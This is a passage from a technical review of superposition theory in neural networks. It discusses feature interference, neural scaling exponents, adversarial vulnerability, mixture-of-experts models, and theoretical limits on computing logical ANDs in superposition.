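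They then trained networks on the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding words such as "the". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the names of the months formed a circle, and January did occur more often with February and December than with August. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but interference from other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

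This suggests that the days of the week may lie in calendar order in language models because neighbouring days occur together more often. But Prieto and colleagues' network is much simpler than a language model, and they also describe circles that form without such correlations. For example, a network that adds numbers on a clock face needs their sines and cosines, and plotting those two values gives a circle. A circle alone therefore doesn't show that correlations in the data caused it.

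Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the useful kind of interference. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires feature vectors of about length 1, so the squared weights for 10,000 words add up to about 10,000. If the network instead stores only the main patterns of co-occurrence, the sum is about the number of dimensions. In a network with 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered together. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay. Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, so their theory gives no general boundary like the one for two independent features.

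Correlations also affect which features end up next to each other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between features in networks that differ only in their random starting weights. With 30 classes in ten dimensions, it reports that two networks' angles had an average correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.88 when correlations ran across all the inputs. If features are independent and alike, a theorist can predict that they will form a pentagon, but not which features will be neighbours.

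### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can respond to several features even when there is a neuron for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity. If sharing happened only because it lowers the loss, it should disappear in this case. By chance, one neuron may start out responding slightly more to "dog" than any other neuron does. If the training rewards sparse activations, it strengthens this lead until no other neuron represents "dog". If the same neuron also happens to lead for "airplane", it can end up representing both.

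We can estimate the number of such accidents. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, and each pair has the same leading neuron with probability $1/m$. In half of these cases the two weights have opposite signs, so a ReLU can separate the features, as in the two-feature example. This gives about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 with 256 neurons and four with 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed fairly well. But no training input contained two features at once, so sharing a neuron did not increase the loss. If features sometimes occurred together, training would favor separating them, and accidents would probably be rarer.

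Incidental polysemanticity and superposition are rival explanations for polysemantic neurons in real networks. In the toy model, doubling the width should halve the number of incidental cases, whereas superposition should end once the network is wide enough to represent every feature separately. Labelling neurons can't show which explanation is right, so Shi and colleagues ask for evidence of overlapping directions and of more recoverable features than dimensions. Even so, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that many researchers and grantmakers treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing.

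### The five questions

Superposition theory does much better here than the linear representation hypothesis did in language models. On question 1, neither the boundary for two features nor the threshold of 3 contains a parameter fitted to trained networks. But there is no public record that the calculations came before the experiments, and the polygons were a surprise. On question 2, the theory gives boundaries and exact fractions. Question 3 is easy because the experimenters generated the features and chose $p$ and $r$.

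The rival explanations predict different results on question 4. A linear network should never gain from having features share dimensions, a network that always shares should do so however dense the features are, and accidental polysemanticity should appear even when there is plenty of room. In the trained networks, sharing appeared as the features became sparse, as superposition theory predicts. The evidence for this pattern is stronger than the evidence for any particular boundary between sharing and not sharing, because the boundaries change with the task and with the settings that theorists compare.

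It is still an open question which toy-network results generalise to real networks (Question 5). Elhage and colleagues thought this was very unclear, though they suggested links to adversarial examples and mixture-of-experts models. Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia experiments show that realistic correlations between features can change the features' geometry.

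## Do superposition's predictions hold in full-sized networks?

A language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as the model grows. The curves, called scaling laws, are roughly power laws, in which part of the loss is inversely proportional to the model's size raised to some exponent. Researchers measured these curves before anyone had an accepted explanation for them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derived an exponent from the geometry of superposition and compared it with real language models. This exponent is the theory's most exact prediction about full-sized networks.

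### Why interference should fall as 1/m

In $m$ dimensions, the squared dot products of a unit vector with $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, by Pythagoras. A second unit vector in a random direction is equally likely to lie along any of these axes, so the expected squared dot product of the two vectors is $1/m$. Even the best arrangement of many vectors lowers this only slightly, as noted earlier.

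Suppose a network stores $n$ features in $m$ dimensions and only feature $j$ is active. Every other output $i$ picks up interference of about $W_i \cdot W_j$, which adds $(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$ to the loss. If $n$ stays fixed, doubling $m$ halves the average squared overlap and therefore the total loss from interference.

The ReLU and the biases complicate this. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the squared overlaps from one active feature add up to about 10, while a network that always outputs zero has an error of only 1. Sharing dimensions is worthwhile only because the ReLU and the negative biases remove most of the interference. Liu and colleagues could not solve for the best weights and biases, but they argue that the best bias is about as large as a typical overlap, $1/\sqrt{m}$. The squared interference that gets past the bias and the squared error that the bias causes would then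 both be proportional to $1/m$, so the exponent would stay the same.

### Common and rare features

Liu and colleagues adapted the toy model of Elhage and colleagues so that some features are more common than others. The $i$-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, so with a larger $\alpha$, a few features account for more of the occurrences.

Under weak superposition, the network represents the $m$ most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features,

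$$\sum_{i>m} \frac{1}{i^\alpha} \approx \int_m^\infty \frac{di}{i^\alpha} = \frac{m^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1},$$

which gives an exponent of $\alpha-1$ when $\alpha$ is above 1. If $\alpha$ is 1.2, doubling the width removes only about 13% of the loss. Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, the loss comes from interference, and doubling the width removes half of it.

The exponent changes again when $\alpha$ is large. Only about $m^2/2$ directions can all have equally small overlaps with one another, so the rarer features beyond that number crowd together. Starting the integral at $m^2/2$ instead of $m$ gives an exponent of $2(\alpha-1)$. In the simulations, the exponent stayed near 1 until $\alpha$ reached about 1.5 and then followed $2(\alpha-1)$.

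This pattern is odd because when two terms add up, the one that falls more slowly normally dominates at large widths. At $\alpha = 1.2$ that would mean an exponent of 0.4, but the simulations gave about 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the error between common and rare features, but they acknowledge that the combined rule is an observation and that they can't predict exactly where it changes. The exponent of 1 therefore rests partly on the simulations.

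To compare weak and strong superposition on the same data, they used weight decay to control how many features the network stored. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which leaves only common features worth storing. Running it in reverse pulled every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network stored rare features too. In a larger experiment with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, they tried three quite different frequency distributions. With strong superposition, the loss was close to a power law in width with an exponent near 1 for all three, while with weak superposition it followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did too.

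### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature. Each feature's direction was the token's row in the output head, the matrix that converts a model's final activations into a score for every possible next token. The rows have to overlap because there are more than 50,000 of them in at most a few thousand dimensions. Their mean squared overlap was roughly $1/m$. Token frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, for which the toy model gives an exponent of 1.

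They measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0.$$

The floor $L_0$ covers loss that doesn't depend on the model's size, such as loss from the unpredictability of language, and it could differ between model families and texts. The fitted exponent $a$ was 0.91 ± 0.04. The exponent inferred from published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from a study of scaling, was 0.88 ± 0.06.

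If the margins are standard errors, the first estimate is slightly more than two standard errors from 1 and the second is exactly two, so taken strictly, both disagree with 1. But the derivation is approximate, and exponents of 1 and 0.91 give similar losses over the models' range of widths. If their widths grow with their number of weights as Chinchilla's do, the widest model is about 13 times as wide as the narrowest. Over that range, the size-dependent loss falls to about 8% of its starting value with an exponent of 1 and to about 10% with 0.91.

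The exponent also depends on the floor. Suppose the losses at widths of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 are 2.8, 2.4 and 2.2. With a floor of 2.0, the loss above the floor halves each time the width doubles, so the exponent is 1. With a floor of 1.9, the losses above the floor are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and the exponent is about 0.8. The result is good evidence that the exponent is near 1 rather than near 0 or 0.5, but we can't distinguish 1 from 0.9 with much confidence.

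The prediction does fairly well on question 1. The Chinchilla results were public beforehand, so anyone could have worked out that the exponent for width was about 0.9, but the geometric argument has no parameter to tune to match it.

The measured overlaps are weaker evidence than the exponent, because a matrix of random numbers would also have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$. They still provide some evidence, since training could have produced larger overlaps by clustering related tokens. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis covers only the output head and doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. The middle layers presumably store many features that aren't tokens, such as "is written in French".

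Wider language models also tend to have more layers, so some of the fitted effect of width may come from depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the loss from limited depth to fall at a similar rate, because developers roughly balance width against depth, but they have no formula for that loss. Comparing models that differ only in width would be a cleaner test.

### Other theories with similar exponents

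Older theories hold that networks learn separate features or skills, starting with the most common. Like weak superposition, they predict an exponent of $\alpha-1$. If the features are tokens, this exponent is close to 0, which the measurements rule out. But the right units may not be tokens. Skills whose frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 1.9$ would give an exponent of 0.9, and the measured exponent alone can't rule out this possibility.

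Other theories predict the same $1/m$ rate without superposition. If $m$ neurons do the same job with independent errors, the squared error of their average falls as $1/m$, and Song and others built a model of scaling on this idea in 2024. Bahri and others derived the same rate for models that grow while their training data stay fixed. Liu and colleagues reply that both results apply mainly to networks with more capacity than they need, whereas a language model must represent far more things than it has dimensions. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rely on the exponent, so the prediction does poorly on question 4.

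Shi and colleagues propose testing whether interference predicts how changing the width or the feature statistics affects the loss. For example, researchers could train models on artificial languages whose token frequencies have $\alpha = 1.1$ or $\alpha = 1.4$. Strong superposition predicts an exponent near 1 for both languages, while weak superposition predicts 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

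Work from 2026 has extended the theory from width to training time. According to Shi and colleagues, Chen and others trained small networks to imitate another network and found that the loss fell as a power law in training time, with an exponent up to ten times larger when the features had to share dimensions. Their analysis doesn't explain why the exponent was similar across their settings, and nobody has established a comparable speed-up in language models.

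### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network err. For example, a classifier may label a photograph of a truck as a car after changes too small for a person to notice. Superposition suggests how this could happen. Interference between features is usually small because few are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features that all push the same output in the same direction.

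For the toy model, we can estimate the size of the effect by ignoring the ReLU and the biases. If an attacker changes the input by a total length of $\eta$, the reading of feature $i$ can change by at most

$$\eta\sqrt{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

For a feature vector of length 1, this equals $\eta/\sqrt{D_i}$, where $D_i$ is the feature's dimensionality. The squared error is therefore proportional to $1/D_i$, the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues found roughly this pattern in their trained toy networks, where vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

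Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism with better controls in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the revised version of the paper on attacks and feature angles. Their network receives several pieces of evidence for each class, passes them through a narrow linear layer and must output the class with the most evidence. Because the correct class can be found by summing the evidence, they could check whether an attack had caused an error or had changed which class was correct.

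They derived the best possible attack from the weights and compared it with attacks that a standard gradient search found. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, versus 0 for random directions. This is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two class scores is exactly the attack they derived. A gradient search should therefore find it whether or not the classes share dimensions.

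The controls that changed the amount of superposition are more informative, because they show that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability in these networks. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the network gave each class its own perpendicular direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With the width fixed, adding classes made the network steadily easier to fool. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. Attacks also transferred to a second network in 98% of cases when correlations in the data gave both networks nearly the same geometry, but in only 5% when the features were uncorrelated.

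The evidence from vision transformers, which apply the language-model design to images, is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the classifier's output and used the output weights for each class as its feature direction. Changing the classifier's answer from "truck" to "car" might also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

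The trend matches their prediction, but part of it follows from the set-up. With only two dimensions, two numbers determine all ten class scores, so an attack that raises one score has little control over the others. The two-dimensional network also classified only 59% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89% at ten dimensions. Most importantly, Shi and colleagues note that resistance to attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer changed width. Giving the classes enough dimensions did not stop the attacks in the vision transformers, although ending the superposition of classes had stopped them in the toy network. Stevinson and colleagues accordingly claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

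### Two measures that disagree

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks by training it on attacked inputs. If superposition causes vulnerability to attacks, this training should reduce superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) confirmed the prediction in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, where adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. They then examined versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to resist attacks of different strengths.

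Gorton and Lewis estimated the amount of superposition from the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders trained on a network's activations. More superposition should make activations harder to rebuild from a fixed number of directions. The networks more resistant to adversarial attacks had lower errors, as predicted. Gorton and Lewis argue that, from Popper's point of view, the hypothesis deserves credit for predicting something surprising even if someone later finds another explanation. The credit should be small, because the prediction was only that the error would fall. Adversarial training could instead have lowered the error by concentrating the activations in fewer dimensions, which would let an autoencoder rebuild them more accurately even if no features overlapped.

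Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different stand-in and got a different answer. They calculate each autoencoder direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Four directions with equal shares of the activation count as four effective features. If one direction has 70% of the activation and the other three have 10% each, they count as about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features, $F$, by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

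By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. The number of effective features grew up to twofold in networks that distinguished two classes, but fell by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features that help resist attacks, while networks short of capacity lose some.

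The two results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis used networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues' explanation suggests that adversarial training should reduce the number of features on such a hard task. Running both measures on the same networks would help settle this. So far, the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition has held on only one of the two measures, and neither measure counts features.

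### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary network, every neuron runs on every input, so a neuron that serves only a rare feature is mostly wasted. A mixture-of-experts model divides a layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Elhage and colleagues reasoned in 2022 that if only active neurons use compute, a network could replace one shared neuron with several dedicated ones without increasing the total. They therefore predicted that mixture-of-experts models would show less superposition.

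*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reports that, as predicted, neurons in toy models with experts have fewer meanings than neurons in ordinary toy models. The models with experts also show no abrupt change as superposition sets in, unlike the ordinary models. Shi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they had found no direct test of the prediction in real language models.

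Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had come close a few months earlier. They compared experts with ordinary layers across 12 language models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and pieces of computer code. For each concept, they trained probes limited to one neuron, then two, four, and so on up to 64. If one neuron is enough, the concept has something like its own neuron. In the experts, one neuron often did nearly as well as many, while ordinary layers usually needed more. The experts' advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of them at a time. Neurons matched single concepts less cleanly in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

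This result is in the predicted direction, and the effect of the share of active experts makes it more convincing. But the probes measure how polysemantic the neurons are, not superposition itself. The comparison may also favour mixture-of-experts models. Herbst and colleagues report the best layer for each concept, and in mixture-of-experts models the best expert as well, so those models get many more chances at a good match.

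They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, to measure the expert's own representation. The router had therefore already done some of the sorting. If 90% of an expert's tokens were examples of the concept, a probe that always answered "yes" would score about 0.95 out of 1 on their measure, which combines false alarms and misses. Repeating the procedure with an untrained router, or choosing from an equal number of neuron groups in ordinary layers, would show how much of the advantage is real.

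### No independent list of features

These tests all face the problem raised in question 3. Calculating how much superposition a layer should have requires knowing how many features there are, how often each is active and how much each affects the loss. Nobody has this information for a language model without already assuming a theory of what features are.

Researchers have partly avoided the problem by deciding in advance what counts as a feature. Liu and colleagues used tokens, and Stevinson and colleagues used image classes. Both choices allow exact measurements, because the full set of tokens or classes is known and the output weights give a direction for each one. But they restrict the tests to the last step of the network, where the designers decided what the outputs would mean. The tests therefore leave out the features that interpretability researchers most want to find, which are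 those nobody specified.

The alternative is to estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, but the estimate varies with the autoencoder's settings. Bereska and colleagues trained small networks on a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, then tried dictionaries of different sizes. The number of effective features levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough, but kept rising under a weak penalty because the autoencoder split single features into several. They therefore recommend comparing networks under identical settings rather than relying on the absolute numbers. But we need an absolute number to tell whether a layer is in superposition, because that means having more features than dimensions.

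A poor feature count also makes failed predictions hard to interpret. Bereska and colleagues gave small transformers that reverse or sort sequences fewer and fewer dimensions, expecting superposition to increase. Instead, the number of effective features never exceeded the number of dimensions, and the networks eventually stopped working. The researchers suggest that the features in these tasks are active too often for sharing dimensions to help. This explanation fits the theory, but they proposed it after seeing the result. With an independent list of the features, they could have first measured how often those features were active and then predicted the width at which the networks would fail.

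## What has been proved about computing in superposition?

A network that stores "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" in shared neurons may also need the combination, for example to predict a French word for a breed. The combination is a logical AND, which is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum can compute it, because a sum that gives 0 for neither feature and 0 for each feature alone also gives 0 for both together. A single ReLU neuron can:

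$$f_1 \wedge f_2 = \text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1).$$

This method uses one neuron per pair, so 1,000 features require 499,500 neurons. Superposition could reduce that number, but computing with shared neurons is harder than storing features in them. Stored features only have to be distinguishable from interference when they are read, whereas in a computation the interference enters the next step along with the signal. The weights for a calculation also remain when its features are absent, so thousands of calculations that should be inactive can respond to interference.

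Theorists study ANDs because they can build other functions from them. For instance, $f_1 + f_2 - 2(f_1 \wedge f_2)$ equals 1 when exactly one of $f_1$ and $f_2$ is 1, and 0 otherwise.

### Neurons that watch random subsets

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues compute every pairwise AND of $m$ yes-or-no features with far fewer than one neuron per pair, assuming that only a few features are active on any input. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs zero unless at least two features in its subset are active. A readout gets the AND of "French" and "dog" by averaging the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both.

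Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each feature with probability 0.05. A pair then shares about $10{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 25$ neurons. If "French" is active without "dog", each of those 25 neurons already has one active feature and needs only one more to fire wrongly. How often this happens depends on how many other features are active. These are the average readings for the pair:

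| "French" and "dog" | 3 features active in total | 20 features active in total |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1.05 | 1.90 |
| Only "French" active | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Neither active | 0.01 | 0.36 |

With three active features, a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases well. When only "French" and two other features are active, the chance of a false reading above 0.5 is less than one in a million for a pair that shares exactly 25 neurons. With 20 active features, the same threshold usually fails.

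Some pairs are unlucky even with three. About three of the 499,500 pairs would share six neurons or fewer, and a pair with six would give a false reading about 2% of the time in the same situation. Hänni and colleagues want a guarantee for every pair, so they connect neurons and features with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of neurons. A pair then shares about $\log^4 m$ neurons on average. They show that every reading can be within $\epsilon$ of the right answer at a width of order

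$$d \sim \frac{\log^8 m}{\epsilon^2}.$$

### When the inputs share neurons too

The random-subset construction above requires each feature to arrive on its own input. In the middle of a network, the features would already be in superposition, so a neuron could receive only estimates of them. Hänni and colleagues handle this with a single weight matrix that linearly reads every feature and then applies the random connections. Their theorem gives a width of about $\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on $\epsilon$, but their abstract gives about $m^{2/3}$.

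A rough estimate suggests that the width $d$ this method needs grows as $m^{2/3}$ rather than $\sqrt{m}$. Each reading of an absent feature is off by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A neuron adds up about $m/\sqrt{d}$ such readings, with random signs, so its total noise is about $\sqrt{m}/d^{3/4}$. The noise is small only if $d$ is well above $m^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million features. At a width of $\sqrt{m}$, or 1,000, the noise would be about 5.6, compared with a signal of 1.

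The theorem could still be right, because it requires only that some suitable network exists. Another result from Hänni and colleagues uses a layer with random weights and never adds up separate readings in this way. For each pair of features, the readout compares neurons in which the two features' weights have the same sign with neurons in which the signs differ. If only one of the two features is active, both groups have the same average output. If both are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so the same-sign group averages about 0.80 and the other group about 0.33, assuming standard normal weights and no other active features. A wide enough random layer therefore makes every pairwise AND readable before any training.

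A probe that finds "French and dog" in a trained layer may be detecting a by-product of random mixing that the network never uses, which matters for question 4, on null baselines. Hänni and colleagues suggest that such mixing could explain why probes can read arbitrary combinations of features from language models.

### Cleaning up between layers

Each AND layer leaves small errors in its outputs, which the next layer takes as input. Over many layers, these errors could grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer between each AND layer and the next.

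The correction layer assigns each feature a random set of neurons, with a random sign (+1 or −1) for each neuron. It multiplies the feature's noisy value by these signs and adds the results to the corresponding neurons. Without noise, every neuron would receive a whole number. The layer then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from several ReLUs. This removes any error smaller than one third. Sometimes three or more active features share a neuron and cause a mistake that rounding can't fix, but this is rare when features are sparse.

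With these layers, a network of width $d$ can imitate a logical circuit with about $d^{1.5}$ gates per layer, again up to logarithmic factors. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit. Only a few gates can be active in each layer of the circuit, and the result holds for all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

The method only works if each feature is either present or absent. A reading of 0.9 can then only be a 1 with some error, so rounding corrects it. If 0.9 could also be a real strength, such as how positive a film review is, rounding would erase that information. Hänni and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the possibility that many features in real networks are not sparse.

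### A lower limit from counting

These constructions show how much width is enough. To study how much is necessary, Adler and Shavit's *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* counts the tasks that a single network design must be able to perform.

Take a list of $m'$ ANDs and require the network to output them in a specified order. There are $m'!$ orders, and each requires a different setting of the weights. Weights that take up $B$ bits have at most $2^B$ settings, so

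$$B \geq \log_2(m'!) \approx m'\log_2 m' - 1.44\,m'.$$

Three ANDs can be arranged in six orders, and two bits have only four settings, so two bits are too few to distinguish them. A million ANDs need about 18.5 million bits. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it covers any activation function and any pattern of connections.

Adler and Shavit extend the proof to networks that make mistakes, as real ones do. They keep only orders that differ from one another in many places, as in an error-correcting code, so a network with some wrong outputs still matches just one order. If the network is allowed to fail on 10% of the inputs in the proof, a million ANDs still need about 14.5 million bits.

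With a fixed number of bits per weight, the number of weights must therefore grow at least in proportion to $m' \log m'$. A layer connecting $d$ neurons to $d$ others has $d^2$ weights, so a network with a fixed number of such layers needs a width at least of order $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$. A single layer with 8-bit weights would need at least about 1,520 neurons to compute a million ANDs. The same kind of limit applies to a network that only rearranges its features and computes nothing new.

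Hänni and colleagues' first construction is consistent with this limit, even though $\log^8 m$ is eventually much smaller than the square root. Its neurons are the same whichever ANDs are wanted and in whatever order. The readout weights determine which ANDs are output and in what order, and the limit on bits counts those weights too. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a version of the task in trained networks, treats the readout as a stand-in for a probe or for later layers that need many of the ANDs. A network with those later layers would have to store the readout weights.

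### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also build a network that keeps both inputs and outputs in superposition. It has a constant number of layers and a width of order $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$, a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ above their lower bound.

They give each output, rather than each input, its own random set of neurons. To compute "French and dog", the network sends both features to the same set, where a bias of −1 cancels either one on its own. It then averages over the set, encodes the result for the next layer and removes the remaining noise with a threshold. They multiply together the matrices for unpacking, routing and repacking in advance, so the network never needs a separate neuron for each feature.

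This works if each feature appears in few ANDs. A feature that appears in many would spread over too many neurons and wrongly activate other outputs. Adler and Shavit set the limit at $m'^{1/4}$ outputs per feature, or about 32 when there are a million outputs in total. Above that limit, they give each feature its own random set of neurons and compute the AND of two features where their sets overlap, much as Hänni and colleagues do. ANDs of a common feature with a rare one need a third method.

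The outputs are exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't build up across a chain of these networks. But the basic version allows only two active features at a time. Extending it to $v$ active features multiplies the required network size by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$. At $v = 50$, $v2^v$ alone is about $5.6 \times 10^{16}$, which makes this construction impractical for layers with that many active features, although a better one might exist.

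### Storing and computing have different capacities

The earlier bounds on linear reading show that, if the number of active features stays fixed, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, $d$. Adler and Shavit's limit implies that the layer can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ new features. Doubling the width can therefore square the number of features a layer stores but only roughly quadruple the number it computes.

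The limit on computing applies to a family of tasks. With too few bits, one design can't produce every ordering of $m'$ ANDs. Nearly all the orderings need long descriptions, but a particular ordering may have a very short one. For example, "All pairs of the 1,000 features, in alphabetical order" specifies 499,500 ANDs in one line. A trained language model computes a single function, so the theorem doesn't give a minimum size for it. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the argument by training one design on many shuffled versions of a text and showing that the resulting functions differ, but they don't prove that the functions would differ.

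The order of the outputs may also matter less inside a network, because a later layer can adapt to any order. Adler and Shavit prove a weaker limit for this case. With 10,000 input features, specifying which million of the roughly 50 million pairs to compute takes about 7 million bits, compared with 18.5 million for specifying the order of a given million. When the network is allowed to make errors, they show only that the number of bits grows at least in proportion to the number of ANDs.

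Converting a number of bits into a number of neurons requires further assumptions. Weights of unlimited precision could hold any amount of information, and a deeper network has more weights at the same width. The square-root formula therefore applies only when the precision and the number of square layers are fixed.

### Circuits in superposition

Other researchers have extended the idea from single gates to whole small networks, which they call "circuits in superposition". They embed many small networks in one large network that has too few neurons to give each its own. Only a few of the small networks may be active on any input. The main claim is that the parameter count limits capacity, so the small networks can't have more weights in total than the large one. If a small network has $w$ neurons per layer and the large one has $d$, the large one can hold something like $d^2/w^2$ small networks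 instead of $d/w$.

The first version's error estimate was sound for one layer but wrong for networks with several layers, because the noise would have grown too much from layer to layer. A corrected construction was published in 2025.

The inactive small networks cause the problem, because signals from the active ones leak into them and their weights pass these signals on as noise to the active ones in the next layer. Suppose 10,000 small networks, each 10 neurons wide, share a network 10,000 neurons wide. Together they have 100,000 neurons per layer, ten times as many as the large network. Without suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, in every layer.

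The corrected version uses the flat part of the ReLU to stop this. It assumes that an inactive small network ignores slight disturbances, so neurons that serve only inactive networks stay at zero and pass nothing on. It copies each small neuron onto several large ones, arranged so that two small networks never share more than one copy of any neuron. It also reshuffles the sharing at each layer, so that the same networks don't keep disturbing each other. If $T$ is the number of small networks and $z$ the number active at once, the typical error in an active one at layer $l$, from the second layer on, is about

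$$\frac{w}{d}\sqrt{(l-1)\,z\,T}.$$

With two active networks in the example, that is 0.14 at the second layer and 0.42 at the tenth, up to an unknown constant. Keeping even the worst errors small limits the number of networks to roughly $d^2/(z^2w^2)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The claim that capacity scales with the parameter count therefore still holds after the correction.

These are estimates rather than theorems. They assume, for instance, that the weights of different small networks are uncorrelated. Building a working example by hand also revealed many details that still needed fixing.

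### What could a measurement contradict?

The constructions are existence proofs, so no trained network can contradict them. They also don't predict a width. For example, the eighth power of the logarithm of a million is about 25 billion in base 2 but 1.3 billion with natural logarithms. Both are consistent with the theorem, because changing the base only changes the unknown constant.

If we use base-2 logarithms, set the constant to 1 and ignore $\epsilon$, the formula gives fewer neurons than one per pair only above about 110,000 features. For 1,000 features it gives 97 million neurons, although 10,000 were enough for nearly all pairs in the earlier example. The eighth power is therefore of little use for estimating how many neurons a network of practical size needs.

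The lower limit on bits has no such constant. By that limit, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights has too few bits to allow for every ordering of more than about 12 million ANDs. To compare a language model with this limit, researchers would first have to count the features that a layer newly computes, which is the problem in question 3.

Toy networks avoid that problem. Researchers could pick 1,000 ANDs, put them in a random order, train a network to compute them and then compress it until it fails. The counting argument gives a minimum of about 8,530 bits for nearly all orders. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning, which removes weights, should both fail before the network shrinks below that size. For a pruned network, the count has to include the bits that record which weights remain, because their positions carry information too. The same minimum applies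 to distillation, which trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one.

Measuring how the smallest working network grows with the task would be more informative. Suppose the number of ANDs rises from 1,000 to 100,000. A network with a separate neuron for each AND needs to be 100 times as wide. Near Adler and Shavit's limit, with fixed precision and depth, it needs to be only about 13 times as wide. An experiment could distinguish these two predictions even if the constants are unknown. For trained networks, though, the second prediction also assumes that training comes close to the limit.

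We can't yet use the limit to determine how far real language models can be pruned or distilled. A particular model's function might have a much shorter description than its weights, and heavily compressing such a model would be consistent with the proof.

In the noise calculations for the corrected version of circuits in superposition, the largest errors appear only from the second layer on, so a toy model with one computing layer would gain little from suppressing them. An experimenter who wants to see noise suppression should use more layers or add noise to the inputs. The construction also implies that each small network should use only a small share of the neurons, because every connection that carries signal also carries noise.

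If a network corrects errors, small changes to its activations should barely affect its output until the changes exceed some size. Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus of this kind in GPT-2 small. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence for error correction, which seems right, since a network could resist small changes without computing in superposition.

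## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

The proofs show that some weights let a layer compute more functions than it has neurons, but they don't show that training produces such weights. Researchers have looked for small trained networks that compute this way, and the best-known candidate probably doesn't.

### Fifty neurons and 100 functions

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) tested a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. As a test case, they trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons on inputs with 100 features. Each feature is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. For each feature $x_i$, the network has to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. A residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output, supplies the $x_i$ part, so the neurons seem to have only the 100 ReLUs left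 to compute.

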